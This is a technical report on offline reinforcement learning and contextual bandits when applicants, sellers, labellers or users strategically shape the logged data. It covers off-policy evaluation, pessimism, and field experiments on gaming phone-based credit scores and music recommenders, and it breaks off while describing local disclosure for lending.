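# Offline reinforcement learning and contextual bandits when interested parties shape the data

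## Learning from recorded decisions, and who can influence the record

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions to collect as much reward as possible over time. In the textbook version, a program tries actions, observes the results and adjusts. Many organisations cannot work that way. A hospital will not let a half-trained program treat patients, and a bank does not want to lend at random to find out who repays. But they do have records of past decisions, with the situation before each one and the outcome after it. Offline reinforcement learning studies how to learn a good decision rule from such records without trying anything new while learning. Contextual bandits are the simplest version of the problem, in which each decision affects only its immediate result.

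People and firms often produce the records, and some of them have a stake in what happens next, but most of the theory treats the records as if nature had produced them. For example, a loan applicant wants the loan, and a seller wants the platform to recommend her product. In this report, the *learner* is the party that collects the data and uses it to choose a rule, such as a bank, a platform, or an AI developer. An *interested party* is anyone who influences the data and gains or loses by what the learner does with it. The standard guarantees don't account for interested parties, and this omission can be traced to a specific place in the mathematics.

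### Bandits, decision processes and logs

In each round of a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context $x$ (an applicant's income and debts), takes an action $a$ (approve or refuse) and receives a reward $r$ (the profit on the loan). It observes only the reward of the chosen action, so a bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether they would have repaid. A *policy* $\pi$ assigns each action a probability $\pi(a\mid x)$ in each context.

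In a Markov decision process, the context becomes a state $s$, and the action affects which state comes next. The transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ depends only on the current state and action. For example, a doctor's choice of drug today changes the patient's condition tomorrow. The goal is now a high expected sum of rewards, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the contextual bandit as a decision process that stops after one step. In a causal diagram, the bandit lacks only the arrow from the action to the next state.

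An *online* learner acts, sees the reward, updates its policy and acts again. Theorists judge it by its *regret*, the reward it lost over all rounds compared with always choosing the best action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines an *offline* learner as one that gets a fixed dataset, the *logged data*, and has no contact with the environment until someone deploys the finished policy. The *logging policy* $\pi_0$ produced the data, and the *target policy* $\pi$ is the one the learner wants to evaluate or adopt. Real systems mix the two modes. Gazi and colleagues describe a cycle of online learning during deployment, offline analysis between deployments, and redeployment. When the system deals with people, each cycle also gives them a new policy to react to.

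### The value of a policy that nobody has run

Suppose the bank wants to know what it would have earned under $\pi$ when all its records come from $\pi_0$. This is *off-policy evaluation*, and the basic tool is a reweighted average, the inverse-propensity estimate:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i .$$

If the bank used to approve a certain kind of applicant 20% of the time and the new policy would approve them 80% of the time, each recorded approval of that kind counts four times and each refusal counts a quarter. In context $x$, action $a$ appears in the log with frequency $\pi_0(a\mid x)$. Multiplying by the ratio $\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x)$ changes this to $\pi(a\mid x)$, so the estimate is right on average.

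The estimate is right only if $\pi_0$ gave some probability to every action that $\pi$ would take. In their lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, Agarwal and Kakade (2019) point out that if the two policies systematically disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of contexts, a bias of order $\varepsilon$ is unavoidable in general. Large weights also increase the amount of data needed. With rewards between 0 and 1 and no weight above $w$, their simplest bound on the error is $w\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability $1-\delta$, so a maximum weight of 4 requires sixteen times as much data as a maximum weight of 1 to get the same bound. Someone also has to know or estimate the logging probabilities, as *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022) notes.

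A *doubly robust* estimator adds a model that predicts rewards. It uses the model's predictions for the target policy's actions and applies the weights only to the prediction errors. A good model therefore reduces the noise, and even a bad one does not bias the result as long as the logging probabilities are correct.

Now write out what the estimate is an estimate of. If contexts arrive with distribution $D$, then

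$$V(\pi)=\sum_x D(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a].$$

The weights replace $\pi_0$ with $\pi$ in the inner sum but leave $D$ unchanged. The $x_i$ in the average are the contexts that arrived while $\pi_0$ was in force. If a different policy $\pi$ brings different contexts, the outer sum should run over another distribution, $D_\pi$, and every record would need a second factor, $D_\pi(x_i)/D_{\pi_0}(x_i)$, which we cannot compute from the log. The doubly robust estimator averages over the same $x_i$, so it has the same problem.

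Agarwal and Kakade explicitly assume a fixed distribution $D$. They add that the estimate describes what would have happened at the time of logging, and predicts the future only if $D$ stays the same. Still, Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, find that work on off-policy evaluation has largely overlooked the case in which people change their own features in response to the policy.

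### Coverage and pessimism

With several steps the weights multiply. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give an example with one state, two actions and a logging policy that picks each action with probability 1/2. To evaluate the policy "always take action 1" over 20 steps, the method keeps only the sequences that match it, about one in a million, and gives each a weight of $2^{20}$. Yet the problem is easy, since a moderate log already shows each action's reward. Methods that use states avoid this exponential growth because they need *coverage* of states and actions rather than of whole sequences. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be how often $\pi$ would visit state $s$ and take action $a$, and let $d^D(s,a)$ be how often that pair occurs in the data. The error in valuing $\pi$ then grows with $\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$, where $C_\pi=\max_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$.

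Choosing the best policy is harder than estimating the value of one. Picking the candidate with the highest estimate requires good coverage of all of them, because a single badly estimated candidate can win by luck. Suppose a bank has offered loan A 10,000 times, with an average reward of 0.60, and loan B four times, with a reward of 1 each time. B has the higher estimate, but a 95% margin of error, computed with the same kind of bound as above, is about 0.014 for A and 0.68 for B. A cautious bank would compare the low ends of the two ranges, roughly 0.59 for A and 0.32 for B, and stay with A.

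*Pessimism* is this caution made general: choose the policy whose value is highest under the worst model compatible with the data. In the version of Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, the learner collects all models of the environment that fit the records about as well as the best-fitting one. Write $\hat V(\pi)$ for the lowest value that any of them gives to $\pi$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest $\hat V$. If the true environment is among the models, then $\hat V(\pi)\le V(\pi)$ for every policy. For the best policy $\pi^*$ it follows that

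$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\hat\pi)$$
$$\phantom{V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)}\;\le\;V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*).$$

The first line holds because the value of $\hat\pi$ is at least its worst-case value, and the second holds because no policy has a higher worst-case value than $\hat\pi$.

So the learner loses at most the true value of the best policy $\pi^*$ minus its worst-case value, and no other policy appears in that bound. If the records cover $\pi^*$ well, the compatible models give it nearly the same value and the difference is small. The records may cover every other policy poorly, because the learner does not choose a policy whose worst-case value is low, and a policy whose worst-case value is high really is at least that good. The argument does not require $\pi^*$ to be the best policy, so it works for any comparison policy. The learner therefore does about as well as the best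 policy that the data cover, even when the overall optimum lies outside them.

With this idea, theorists have gone from requiring data that cover all policies to requiring data that cover one, and for methods that learn a model of the environment they have settled how much data the task needs in the worst case, according to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes conservatism about actions outside the data as still the field's dominant design principle. But the two lines above depend on there being one true environment that stays the same whichever policy the learner deploys.

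### Two shifts, and a bank that checks files

Levine and colleagues call distributional shift the fundamental challenge of offline learning. A new policy leads to states that the old one seldom visited, where the learner's estimates are poor. To show how errors accumulate, they consider a program that learns to copy correct actions from a log and errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step on familiar states. Once it reaches an unfamiliar state, it may keep erring for the rest of the run, so the upper bound on its expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps is proportional to $\varepsilon H^2$. If it is trained with correct labels for the states it actually reaches, the bound is proportional to $\varepsilon H$. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, $\varepsilon H^2$ is 100 and $\varepsilon H$ is 1.

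In this kind of shift, the learner's policy changes while the environment's transition probabilities stay the same. The log has too few examples from some regions. More data from those regions would fix the problem, and pessimism keeps the learner out of them in the meantime.

In a *policy-dependent shift*, other parties see the new policy, or feel its effects, and change what they do. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024) observes that research on learning policies under distribution shift has mostly dealt with external changes that would have happened under any policy.

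A small made-up game shows the difference, and supplies the vocabulary. A bank can give each loan application a quick check or a full check, which costs it 1. The applicant can report honestly or pad the file. A padded file gets past a quick check and wins a bigger loan, on which the bank earns less; a full check exposes it and the bank refuses the loan. For an applicant to whom padding costs nothing, the payoffs are:

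| | Applicant reports honestly | Applicant pads the file |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check | bank 3, applicant 2 | bank 1, applicant 3 |
| Full check | bank 2, applicant 2 | bank −1, applicant 0 |

For one applicant in four, the effort or guilt of padding reduces the payoff by 1.5, and for the rest there is no reduction. The size of this reduction is the applicant's *private type*, which is something an interested party knows about itself and the learner does not. A party's *best response* is the action that serves it best, given what the others do. Under a quick check, the best response for applicants with no reduction is to pad, which yields 3 instead of the 2 from honesty. The other applicants stay honest, because padding would yield them only 1.5. Under a full check, everyone is honest.

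A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. When the bank faces someone who can pad a file at no cost, and neither sees the other's choice before acting, the only equilibrium is a quick check and a padded file. The bank would prefer honest files and full checks, but that pair is not an equilibrium because a bank that expected honest files would avoid the cost of a full check.

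The bank benefits from moving first. In *leader-follower* play, also called Stackelberg play, one party publicly commits to a policy and the others respond to it. A bank that commits to full checks gets honest files and earns 2. It can do better by announcing that it will fully check slightly more than a third of files, chosen at random. Padding then brings a little less than 2 on average, so nobody pads, and the bank earns almost 2.67.

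Now suppose this bank has for years fully checked nine files in ten, at random and openly. Nobody has padded, since padding would have brought an applicant only 0.3 on average. The bank earned 2.1 per file, and an analyst asks what it would earn with quick checks only. Both actions occur in the log with known probabilities, so the coverage condition holds, and the inverse-propensity estimate is 3. After the change, three quarters of applicants start to pad, and the bank earns 1.5 per file. A longer log would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Pessimism would not have helped either if every model in the set took applicants' behaviour as fixed, because with enough records even the worst model compatible with the log would give a value close to 3.

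One can instead include the behaviour in the model, as Yu, Yang and Fan (2022) do in *Strategic Decision-Making in the Presence of Information Asymmetry* with a "strategic Markov decision process". The learner announces a policy. At each step, a new agent arrives with a private type and takes the action that maximises its own immediate reward. The learner sees neither the type nor the action, only an observation that the agent has influenced. Pessimism over such models can again give a guarantee, but it depends on an assumption about how people respond, here that they are short-sighted and always choose their best response.

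### Who can change what

Different interested parties can influence different parts of the record. The context is the most exposed, because the learner often has to rely on what people report. Applicants can also change it by paying down a debt before they apply. In *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts* (2025), users arrive one at a time and describe themselves to a system, such as a clinical trial or an online recommender. They may misdescribe themselves to get a better result in their single round. In *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024), the available actions have owners, such as sellers who report the features of their own products and want the platform to choose them as often as possible.

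Sometimes a log records the context accurately but the wrong action. When a platform recommends one action and the customer takes another, the log contains the recommendation, but the outcome comes from what the customer did. Yu and colleagues treat this noncompliance as a special case of their model.

An interested party can also influence the feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention earlier work on a bandit in which the chosen arm (the field's word for an action) privately collects the reward and passes only a share of it to the learner. Developers of language models rely on a less direct kind of feedback, preference labels, in which people compare two answers and mark the better one. A labeller can misreport her preferences to bring the finished model closer to what she wants. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method *strategyproof*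 if no labeller can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the other labellers report.

In a process with several steps, private types can also affect the next state. The type is then an unobserved confounder, or hidden common cause, and *The Sample Complexity of Online Strategic Decision Making with Information Asymmetry* (2025) describes it as confounding both rewards and transitions. For example, determined college applicants may retake an admissions test more often and also do better at college later. The records then show that high scores go with good results, but a college that pushes everyone to retake the test will not get the gain the records suggest.

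Interested parties also differ in when they act. Labellers act before any policy exists, anticipating the one that will be trained on their labels, and their influence ends once the dataset is closed. Sellers on a platform that learns online act in every round, and each round's feedback becomes part of the next round's data. Applicants in the log responded to the old policy, and those who arrive after deployment will respond to the new one. Screening the log for false entries makes sense against labellers, but it would not have helped the bank with the quick checks, because its log had no false entries.

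The effect of a change on the estimates depends on whether it is *gaming*, which alters how a party looks to the learner but not the outcome, or *improvement*, which alters the outcome itself. A student who studies to raise a test score, the example in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020), improves by learning more. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, make the distinction causal. If a company screens programmers by their contributions to open-source software, applicants who respond by contributing more are improving if contributing makes people more skilled, but gaming if skilled people merely tend to contribute. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) gives the corresponding condition for pure gaming, which is that none of the features people change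 directly or indirectly causes the outcome.

Improvement and gaming affect the formula for $V(\pi)$ differently. When people improve by changing features that cause the outcome, $D$ changes but $\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a]$ can stay the same, so a reward model fitted to the old log remains usable once the learner estimates the new $D$. The lending model of Vo and colleagues is an example, since the bank's profit depends on the applicant's features after the change. Gaming changes both $D$ and $\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a]$, because a given $x$ no longer indicates the same true features. The sellers in the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues only game, because the reward depends on the product's true features, whatever the seller reports.

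Knowing which features a policy uses is not enough to tell whether people will game it or improve. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the policy scores people only on a feature that has no effect on the outcome, yet people improve because changing that feature together with a causal one is easier than changing it alone. They also remark that the word "gaming" usually carries the system operator's moral judgement, and cite the argument that people can have a legitimate claim to some control over the rules used to make decisions about them.

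In this literature, *corruption* means arbitrary alteration of a bounded share or amount of the data, with no assumption about motive. A method that tolerates corruption works whatever the reason for the tampering, but its guarantee weakens as the amount of tampering grows. An interested party, by contrast, has a goal and need not have a limit. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that their sellers may shade every report in every round, so guarantees that assume a bounded budget become vacuous. But the learner can use an interested party's goal to discourage tampering. People who pad files because it benefits them will stop when it no longer does, and the bank could remove the benefit by announcing its checks. The learner can't rely on such incentives against corruption, because the definition assumes nothing about what the tamperer wants.

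## Two experiments on whether people change their behaviour for an algorithm

The applicants in the bank example knew the bank's policy, worked out their payoffs and always took the better option. Real people may not know the policy, may not find it worth the trouble to respond, or may respond in a way that hurts them. Two experiments measured how people respond. In Kenya, researchers paid smartphone owners according to how an app classified them. In an online study, researchers gave listeners different descriptions of how a music player learns their taste.

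### Paying people to change their phone habits

Phone-based lenders in Kenya score applicants with statistical models of their phone use. In 2018, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Some borrowers learn which behaviour raises their scores. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites the case as a reason to test scoring rules on people who have something to gain.

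The researchers built an app that imitates such a lender, and 1,557 people in Nairobi installed it. The app recorded over 1,000 indicators of phone use, from calls and texts to battery level. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to a prediction of some personal characteristic, such as income or the score on an intelligence test. They had already measured these characteristics, mostly in an initial survey. Making more calls to look rich does not make anyone richer, so every response to the payments was gaming rather than improvement.

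In control weeks, pay did not depend on phone use, and the app recorded people's natural behaviour. In other weeks, participants got a "simple challenge" that paid for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. In the last weeks of the study, they got "complex challenges", which paid up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner or an intelligent person.

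The researchers used the simple challenges to measure how hard it is for people to change a habit. They drew the reward for each call or text at random, so they could compare people who had more to gain from changing with people who had less.

### Fitting a rule to behaviour after people respond

Suppose someone's natural behaviour is $x_0$, say the number of calls she makes in an ordinary week, and a rule pays her $\alpha+\beta x$ for making $x$ calls. Björkegren and colleagues assume that moving away from $x_0$ has a quadratic cost, $\tfrac12 C(x-x_0)^2$, so the first extra call is easy and each further one is harder. One more call brings her $\beta$ and costs her $C(x-x_0)$. She stops when the two are equal, which gives

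$$x^*=x_0+C^{-1}\beta .$$

With several habits, $x$ and $\beta$ become vectors and $C$ a matrix, and the formula stays the same.

The estimated costs mostly look sensible. For outgoing texts, $C$ is about 0.035 cents per text squared, so a reward of one cent per text should lead to about 29 extra texts a week. A reward of one cent per call should lead to about two extra outgoing calls ($C = 0.48$) or slightly less than one extra incoming call ($C = 1.11$). Rewards hardly changed the average length of a person's calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change a habit as someone at the 10th, and only a small part of this variation was associated with self-reported technical skill.

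Now let $y_i$ be the amount that person $i$ should get, given their true characteristic. A standard regression picks $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to bring $\alpha+\beta x_{0,i}$ close to $y_i$, as if behaviour would stay where it was. The "strategy-robust" estimator uses the behaviour that the rule itself will cause:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\;\sum_i\left(y_i-\alpha-\beta^{\top}\!\left(x_{0,i}+C_i^{-1}\beta\right)\right)^2 .$$

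Since $\beta$ now appears twice, changing a weight changes both the prediction and the data.

In a simple example, two people have natural values 1 and 3 and should get 1 and 3. Only the first can change her behaviour, at cost $C=1$. The standard rule, $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=0$, fits the old data perfectly. Once the rule is public, the first person moves from 1 to 2, so the observed values become 2 and 3. The table compares this rule with two others.

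| How the learner fits the rule | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | Values after people respond | Payments | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To natural behaviour (1 and 3) | 1 | 0 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| Again, to the observed 2 and 3 | 2 | −3 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 4 |
| To behaviour after the response | 1 | −0.5 | 2 and 3 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.5 |

Refitting makes things worse. The new rule matches the observed 2 and 3, but it doubles the reward for moving, so the first person moves further and the two people become impossible to tell apart. The robust fit keeps the slope and lowers everyone's payment by a half. It still makes errors, but no other linear rule does better once people have responded.

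If the second person could move just as easily, the values would become 2 and 4, and lowering the intercept by 1 would restore a perfect fit. The fit worsens when people differ in how easily they can move, because a high value can then mean either a high natural value or a low cost of gaming, and the learner can't distinguish the two. If the first person's cost falls to one half, a slope of 1 raises her value to 3, the same as the second person's. A slope of one half raises it only to 2, so the weaker incentive separates them better, and the robust fit uses it.

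The Kenyan rules changed in the same way. The standard rule for predicting income paid 0.63 cents for each outgoing call, deducted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text and added a little for incoming texts. The robust rule paid 0.54 cents for each outgoing call, cut the deduction for outgoing texts to 0.11 cents, and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change. But if the people who find gaming easy are also the ones the learner wants to select, gaming is informative, and the estimator tends to increase the weight on habits they can change instead of shrinking it.

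### The price of disclosing the rule

In the complex challenges, the researchers compared robust rules with rules from LASSO, a standard regression method that drops weak predictors. They limited each rule to three habits so that people could read it on a small screen. Participants in the secret condition learned only which characteristic would earn them money. Those in the disclosed condition also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what different amounts of calling and texting would earn. The errors below are root mean squared differences between what people got and what they should have got, across all characteristics.

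| | Rule secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure therefore raised the error of the standard rules by 23%. A learner who disclosed the rule and switched to the robust method at the same time would raise the error by 9.3%, from $3.78 to $4.13. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, put this second increase at roughly 8%. Both versions measure the increase from the standard rule's error under secrecy. Measured from the robust rule's own error under secrecy, the increase is about 11%.

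The standard errors on the two main figures are 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The difference between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant for all characteristics together ($p=0.021$) but not for income alone ($p=0.495$). Phone habits explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so most of the error would have existed without gaming. A lender with better predictors could lose a larger share of its accuracy to gaming.

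Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they chose characteristics partly because the standard and robust methods gave sufficiently different rules for them, a criterion that was not in their registered plan. This makes sense for a stress test with a limited budget, but it probably makes the robust method look more useful than it would be for a characteristic chosen at random. They also report mistakes in some of the rules they deployed, including cost estimates that were not the best fit to the data. They calculate that the median deployed rule still had an expected gain equal to 90% of the gain from a correct one.

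Measuring the costs took months of paid challenges, which few lenders would want to repeat. As a cheaper substitute, the researchers asked 171 people, most of them online workers, to guess how much Kenyans would change each habit for a given reward. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, rules based on the guesses achieved about four fifths of the robust method's gain for income in simulations, though none of its gain for intelligence. It may be enough to know roughly which habits a rule should avoid using.

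### How closely people followed the model

If costs are quadratic, doubling the reward for a habit should double the change in it. This was roughly true in the simple challenges. People seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards, but few faced penalties, so the evidence is limited.

The complex challenges were a harder test. For each rule, Björkegren and colleagues estimated whether people on average moved each habit in the direction that paid. The estimated effects had the right sign 75% of the time when people could see the rule, but the wrong sign 61% of the time when it was secret. For example, the income rule rewarded calls and penalised texts. When it was secret, people made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts than in control weeks. When they could see it, they made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. These four estimates are too imprecise to mean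 much individually, but the overall pattern is clearer. At a 5% significance level, chance alone would give about 2.5% of effects a statistically significant wrong sign. The actual share was 3.5% for disclosed rules and 21% for secret ones.

So most of the responses in the wrong direction came from people who had to guess the rule. Someone who texts more to look rich, because they believe rich people text a lot, is choosing a best response to a rule that doesn't exist. Such mistakes are a problem for models that assume people know the policy, but they don't show that people fail to pursue their interests.

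The size of the response fits the model less well. From the measured costs, the researchers predicted that disclosure would raise the error of the standard rules from $3.66 in control weeks to $7.78, but it rose only to $4.64, about a quarter of the predicted increase. For the robust rules, they predicted an error of $4.02 and measured $4.13. One possible reason for the gap under the standard rules is that weekly pay was capped at 1,000 shillings, while the formula puts no limit on the incentive. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the model is sometimes too pessimistic about the standard rules. They suggest that the method works by avoiding rules that invite gaming, and that it doesn't need to predict exactly how much gaming will occur.

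In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt used the earlier version of the experiment in a wider argument against models in which everyone knows the rule and responds perfectly. They pointed out that the Kenyan responses were noisy and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

Suppose a lender wants to approve people whose natural score is at least 50, and everyone would make the effort to raise their score by up to ten points to get a loan. If the pass mark is 50 and people respond perfectly, only those between 40 and 50 move, all to exactly 50. This leaves no scores just below the mark, which is rare in real data. The lender does best by setting the mark at 60, which only people with a natural score of 50 or more will bother to reach. If everyone responds this way, the lender sorts applicants perfectly, although those between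 50 and 60 have to make an effort to get a loan they already deserved. But if a third of applicants don't respond at all, the lender refuses those among them who score between 50 and 60, even though it wanted to approve them. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose including noise in the model of how people respond.

The later Kenyan analysis supports them. Björkegren and colleagues tested how well different models of behaviour ranked the disclosed rules by their actual error. A model in which people differ only in ways the survey had measured did no better than assuming that nobody would respond. Adding some random variation in gaming ability improved the ranking, but adding too much made it worse than assuming no response. The researchers monitored the fit while the experiment was running, so this is not a fully independent test. Still, the result is a problem for guarantees that assume perfect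 best responses, such as Yu and colleagues'.

### Listeners who teach the algorithm

A borrower wants a loan whether or not she can repay it. A listener usually wants a music service to get her taste right, and may still behave differently for its benefit. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, model this with two kinds of user. At each step $t$ a platform recommends an item $Z_t$, and the user responds with a behaviour $B_t$, such as listening for 50 seconds and pressing "like". The user's enjoyment is $U(Z_t,B_t)$. A *naive* user picks the behaviour with the highest immediate enjoyment. A *strategic* user has a belief about how the algorithm turns behaviour into recommendations, and chooses a way of behaving that maximises

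$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(Z_t,B_t)\right]$$

under that belief, which may be wrong. With only one step left, the two behave the same.

Suppose a user values a cat video at 1. She believes that clicking on it will fill her next ten slots with cat videos worth 0.2 each, because she will soon tire of them, and that scrolling past will fill those slots with a mixture of videos worth 0.5 each. If she is naive, she clicks, but if she is strategic, she compares $1+10\times0.2=3$ with $0+10\times0.5=5$ and scrolls past. Her taste is the same in both cases, but the log records a click only in the first.

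To find out which kind of user is more realistic, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 participants. Half expected personal recommendations at the end of the study. The other half knew only that the researchers would use their behaviour to learn about people's musical preferences. Everyone first listened as they would on their usual service. Before a second session, each participant read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of how the algorithm learns. One said it mainly uses likes and dislikes, and another said it mainly uses how long people stay on a song. The researchers controlled the actual recommendations, so differences in behaviour could not come from an algorithm that had already adapted to its users.

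Participants who read that the algorithm used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as participants who read that it used listening time. The descriptions also affected how much listening time varied from song to song. The effects appeared across the range of participants, including older people, whom one might expect to be naive. Both groups had received information, so part of the 1.9-fold difference may come from people who stopped pressing buttons they thought were useless.

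Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. Someone who reads that likes matter may take it as a hint to press "like". Cen and colleagues respond mainly by comparing people who expected recommendations with people who didn't. Both groups could have taken the same hint, yet they behaved differently on almost every measure, as one would expect if people were trying to improve their own recommendations. The promise of recommendations could also have made people more attentive to the instructions, so some demand effect may remain, but it would have to depend on having something to gain.

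In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants reported acting strategically on the platforms they normally use. Some ignored things they liked so that they wouldn't be shown too many of them. Others browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. Self-reports like these don't show how often people do this. Many participants also said they didn't want to manipulate their algorithm.

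### What the records miss

The data from the Kenyan control weeks were collected under a policy that did not depend on phone use. They made the standard rules look more accurate than they were after disclosure, just as the bank's old log made quick checks look more profitable than they were.

The experiment could correct for this because the researchers randomised the incentives. The learner needs the usual coverage of actions and must also try different rules on people who know about them. If a lender has published one scoring rule for years, its log lacks that variation and may record people already gaming the rule. The appendix extends the estimator to this situation, but the learner must still randomly vary the reward for each habit.

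In the music experiment, the problem is in the feedback. Many recommenders count a like as a reward, and standard off-policy evaluation assumes that the chance of a like depends only on the listener and the song. Cen and colleagues found that it also depends on how the listener thinks the system works. If their ratio held on a real service, switching from learning from likes to learning from listening time could cut likes almost in half once users heard about it, even though nobody's taste had changed. An analyst might conclude that the new recommendations were worse, and inverse-propensity weights would not correct the mistake.

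Neither team trained an offline reinforcement learner or a contextual bandit on the behaviour it recorded. The Kenyan rules were linear formulas that paid out once a week, and the music player did not learn from its listeners during the study. The experiments therefore can't show how much reward such a learner would lose over a long sequence of decisions. They also provide little evidence about how people discover a secret rule over time. In Kenya, the researchers made sure that nobody faced a secret challenge for a characteristic after seeing its formula. This kept earlier disclosures from affecting the comparison, but it also prevented the kind of learning that the man with 30 SIM cards relied on.

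## Estimating the value of a lending policy when applicants adapt

Suppose half of a bank's applicants have high savings and half have low savings. The bank earns 10 on a loan to someone with high savings and loses 10 on a loan to someone with low savings. Until now it has approved half of each group at random, so nobody had a reason to change their savings. The bank wants to know what it would earn by approving only applicants with high savings. Approved applicants with high savings make up a quarter of the log. Inverse-propensity weighting counts each of them twice and drops approved applicants with low savings, so the estimate is $0.25\times 2\times 10=5$ per applicant.

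Once the bank announces the policy, half of the low group moves into the high category. They could do this in two ways, and the log is identical in both cases. If they only temporarily deposited a relative's money in their accounts, they are gaming, and loans to them still lose 10. The bank then earns 10 on half of all applicants and loses 10 on a quarter, an average of 2.5 per applicant. If they built up real savings and now repay as well as other savers, they have improved, and the bank earns 10 on three quarters of all applicants, an average of 7.5 per applicant.

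The bank has to predict both how many people will move and how much a loan to a mover is worth. An analyst who correctly expected half of the low group to move, and applied the logged profit of 10 to everyone with high savings, would estimate the policy's value at 7.5. That estimate is correct under improvement but three times the true value under gaming. The method of Vo and colleagues predicts the movement and assumes improvement.

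### What refused applicants reveal

A bank that publishes its criteria sees only the features with which people finally apply. It doesn't know where they started or how hard the change was, so it can't predict what they would have done under another policy. Vo and colleagues call this *global disclosure*. They propose *local disclosure*, in which the bank gives out information about its policy only after someone has applied:

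1. An applicant applies with original features $x_0$, and the bank approves with probability $\pi(x_0)$.
2. If it refuses, it sends the applicant at least two recommended changes, such as paying off some debt, and states the chance of approval after each.
3. The applicant makes one of these changes or none.
4. Anyone who has made a change reapplies with the new features $x_1$, and the bank approves with probability $\pi(x_1)$.

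The log now contains both $x_0$ and $x_1$ for everyone who was refused. It also contains evidence about costs, because the model says how people choose. Let $d(x,x_0)$ be the effort of getting from $x_0$ to $x$, which is the same for everyone and known to the bank. Each applicant has a private cost sensitivity $\alpha$ and picks the option with the highest value of

$$\pi(x)-\alpha\, d(x,x_0).$$

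For example, someone with a 20% chance of approval gets two recommendations:

| Option | Chance of approval | Distance | Value to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | 0.2 | 0 | $0.2$ |
| Near change | 0.5 | 1 | $0.5-\alpha$ |
| Far change | 0.8 | 3 | $0.8-3\alpha$ |

The far change beats the near one if $0.3>2\alpha$, so people with $\alpha$ below 0.15 choose it. The near change beats staying the same if $\alpha$ is below 0.3. The bank can therefore infer that an applicant who makes the near change has an $\alpha$ between 0.15 and 0.3, and that one who does nothing has an $\alpha$ above 0.3. If two recommendations were equally far away and equally likely to succeed, the bank would have to guess how people choose between them, so the method requires recommendations at different distances.

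The idea of recommending actions comes from *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), which focused on the applicant's welfare. An applicant who sees only a simplified description of the scoring model has to work out which changes would help, and may make one that leaves them worse off. If each recommendation comes with the true chance of approval, the applicant's best choice can't be worse than changing nothing.

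### From choices to the value of a policy

One observation per person gives only a range for $\alpha$, so the bank needs a model to combine them. Vo and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ follows a log-normal distribution, which means that its logarithm is normally distributed:

$$\ln\alpha\mid x_0\;\sim\;\mathcal N\!\left(\beta^\top\phi(x_0)+\beta_0,\;\sigma^2\right).$$

Here $\phi(x_0)$ is a chosen summary of the original features, so that, for example, people with more debt can be more sensitive to cost on average. The spread $\sigma$ is the same for everyone. The bank picks the parameters that make the observed ranges most likely.

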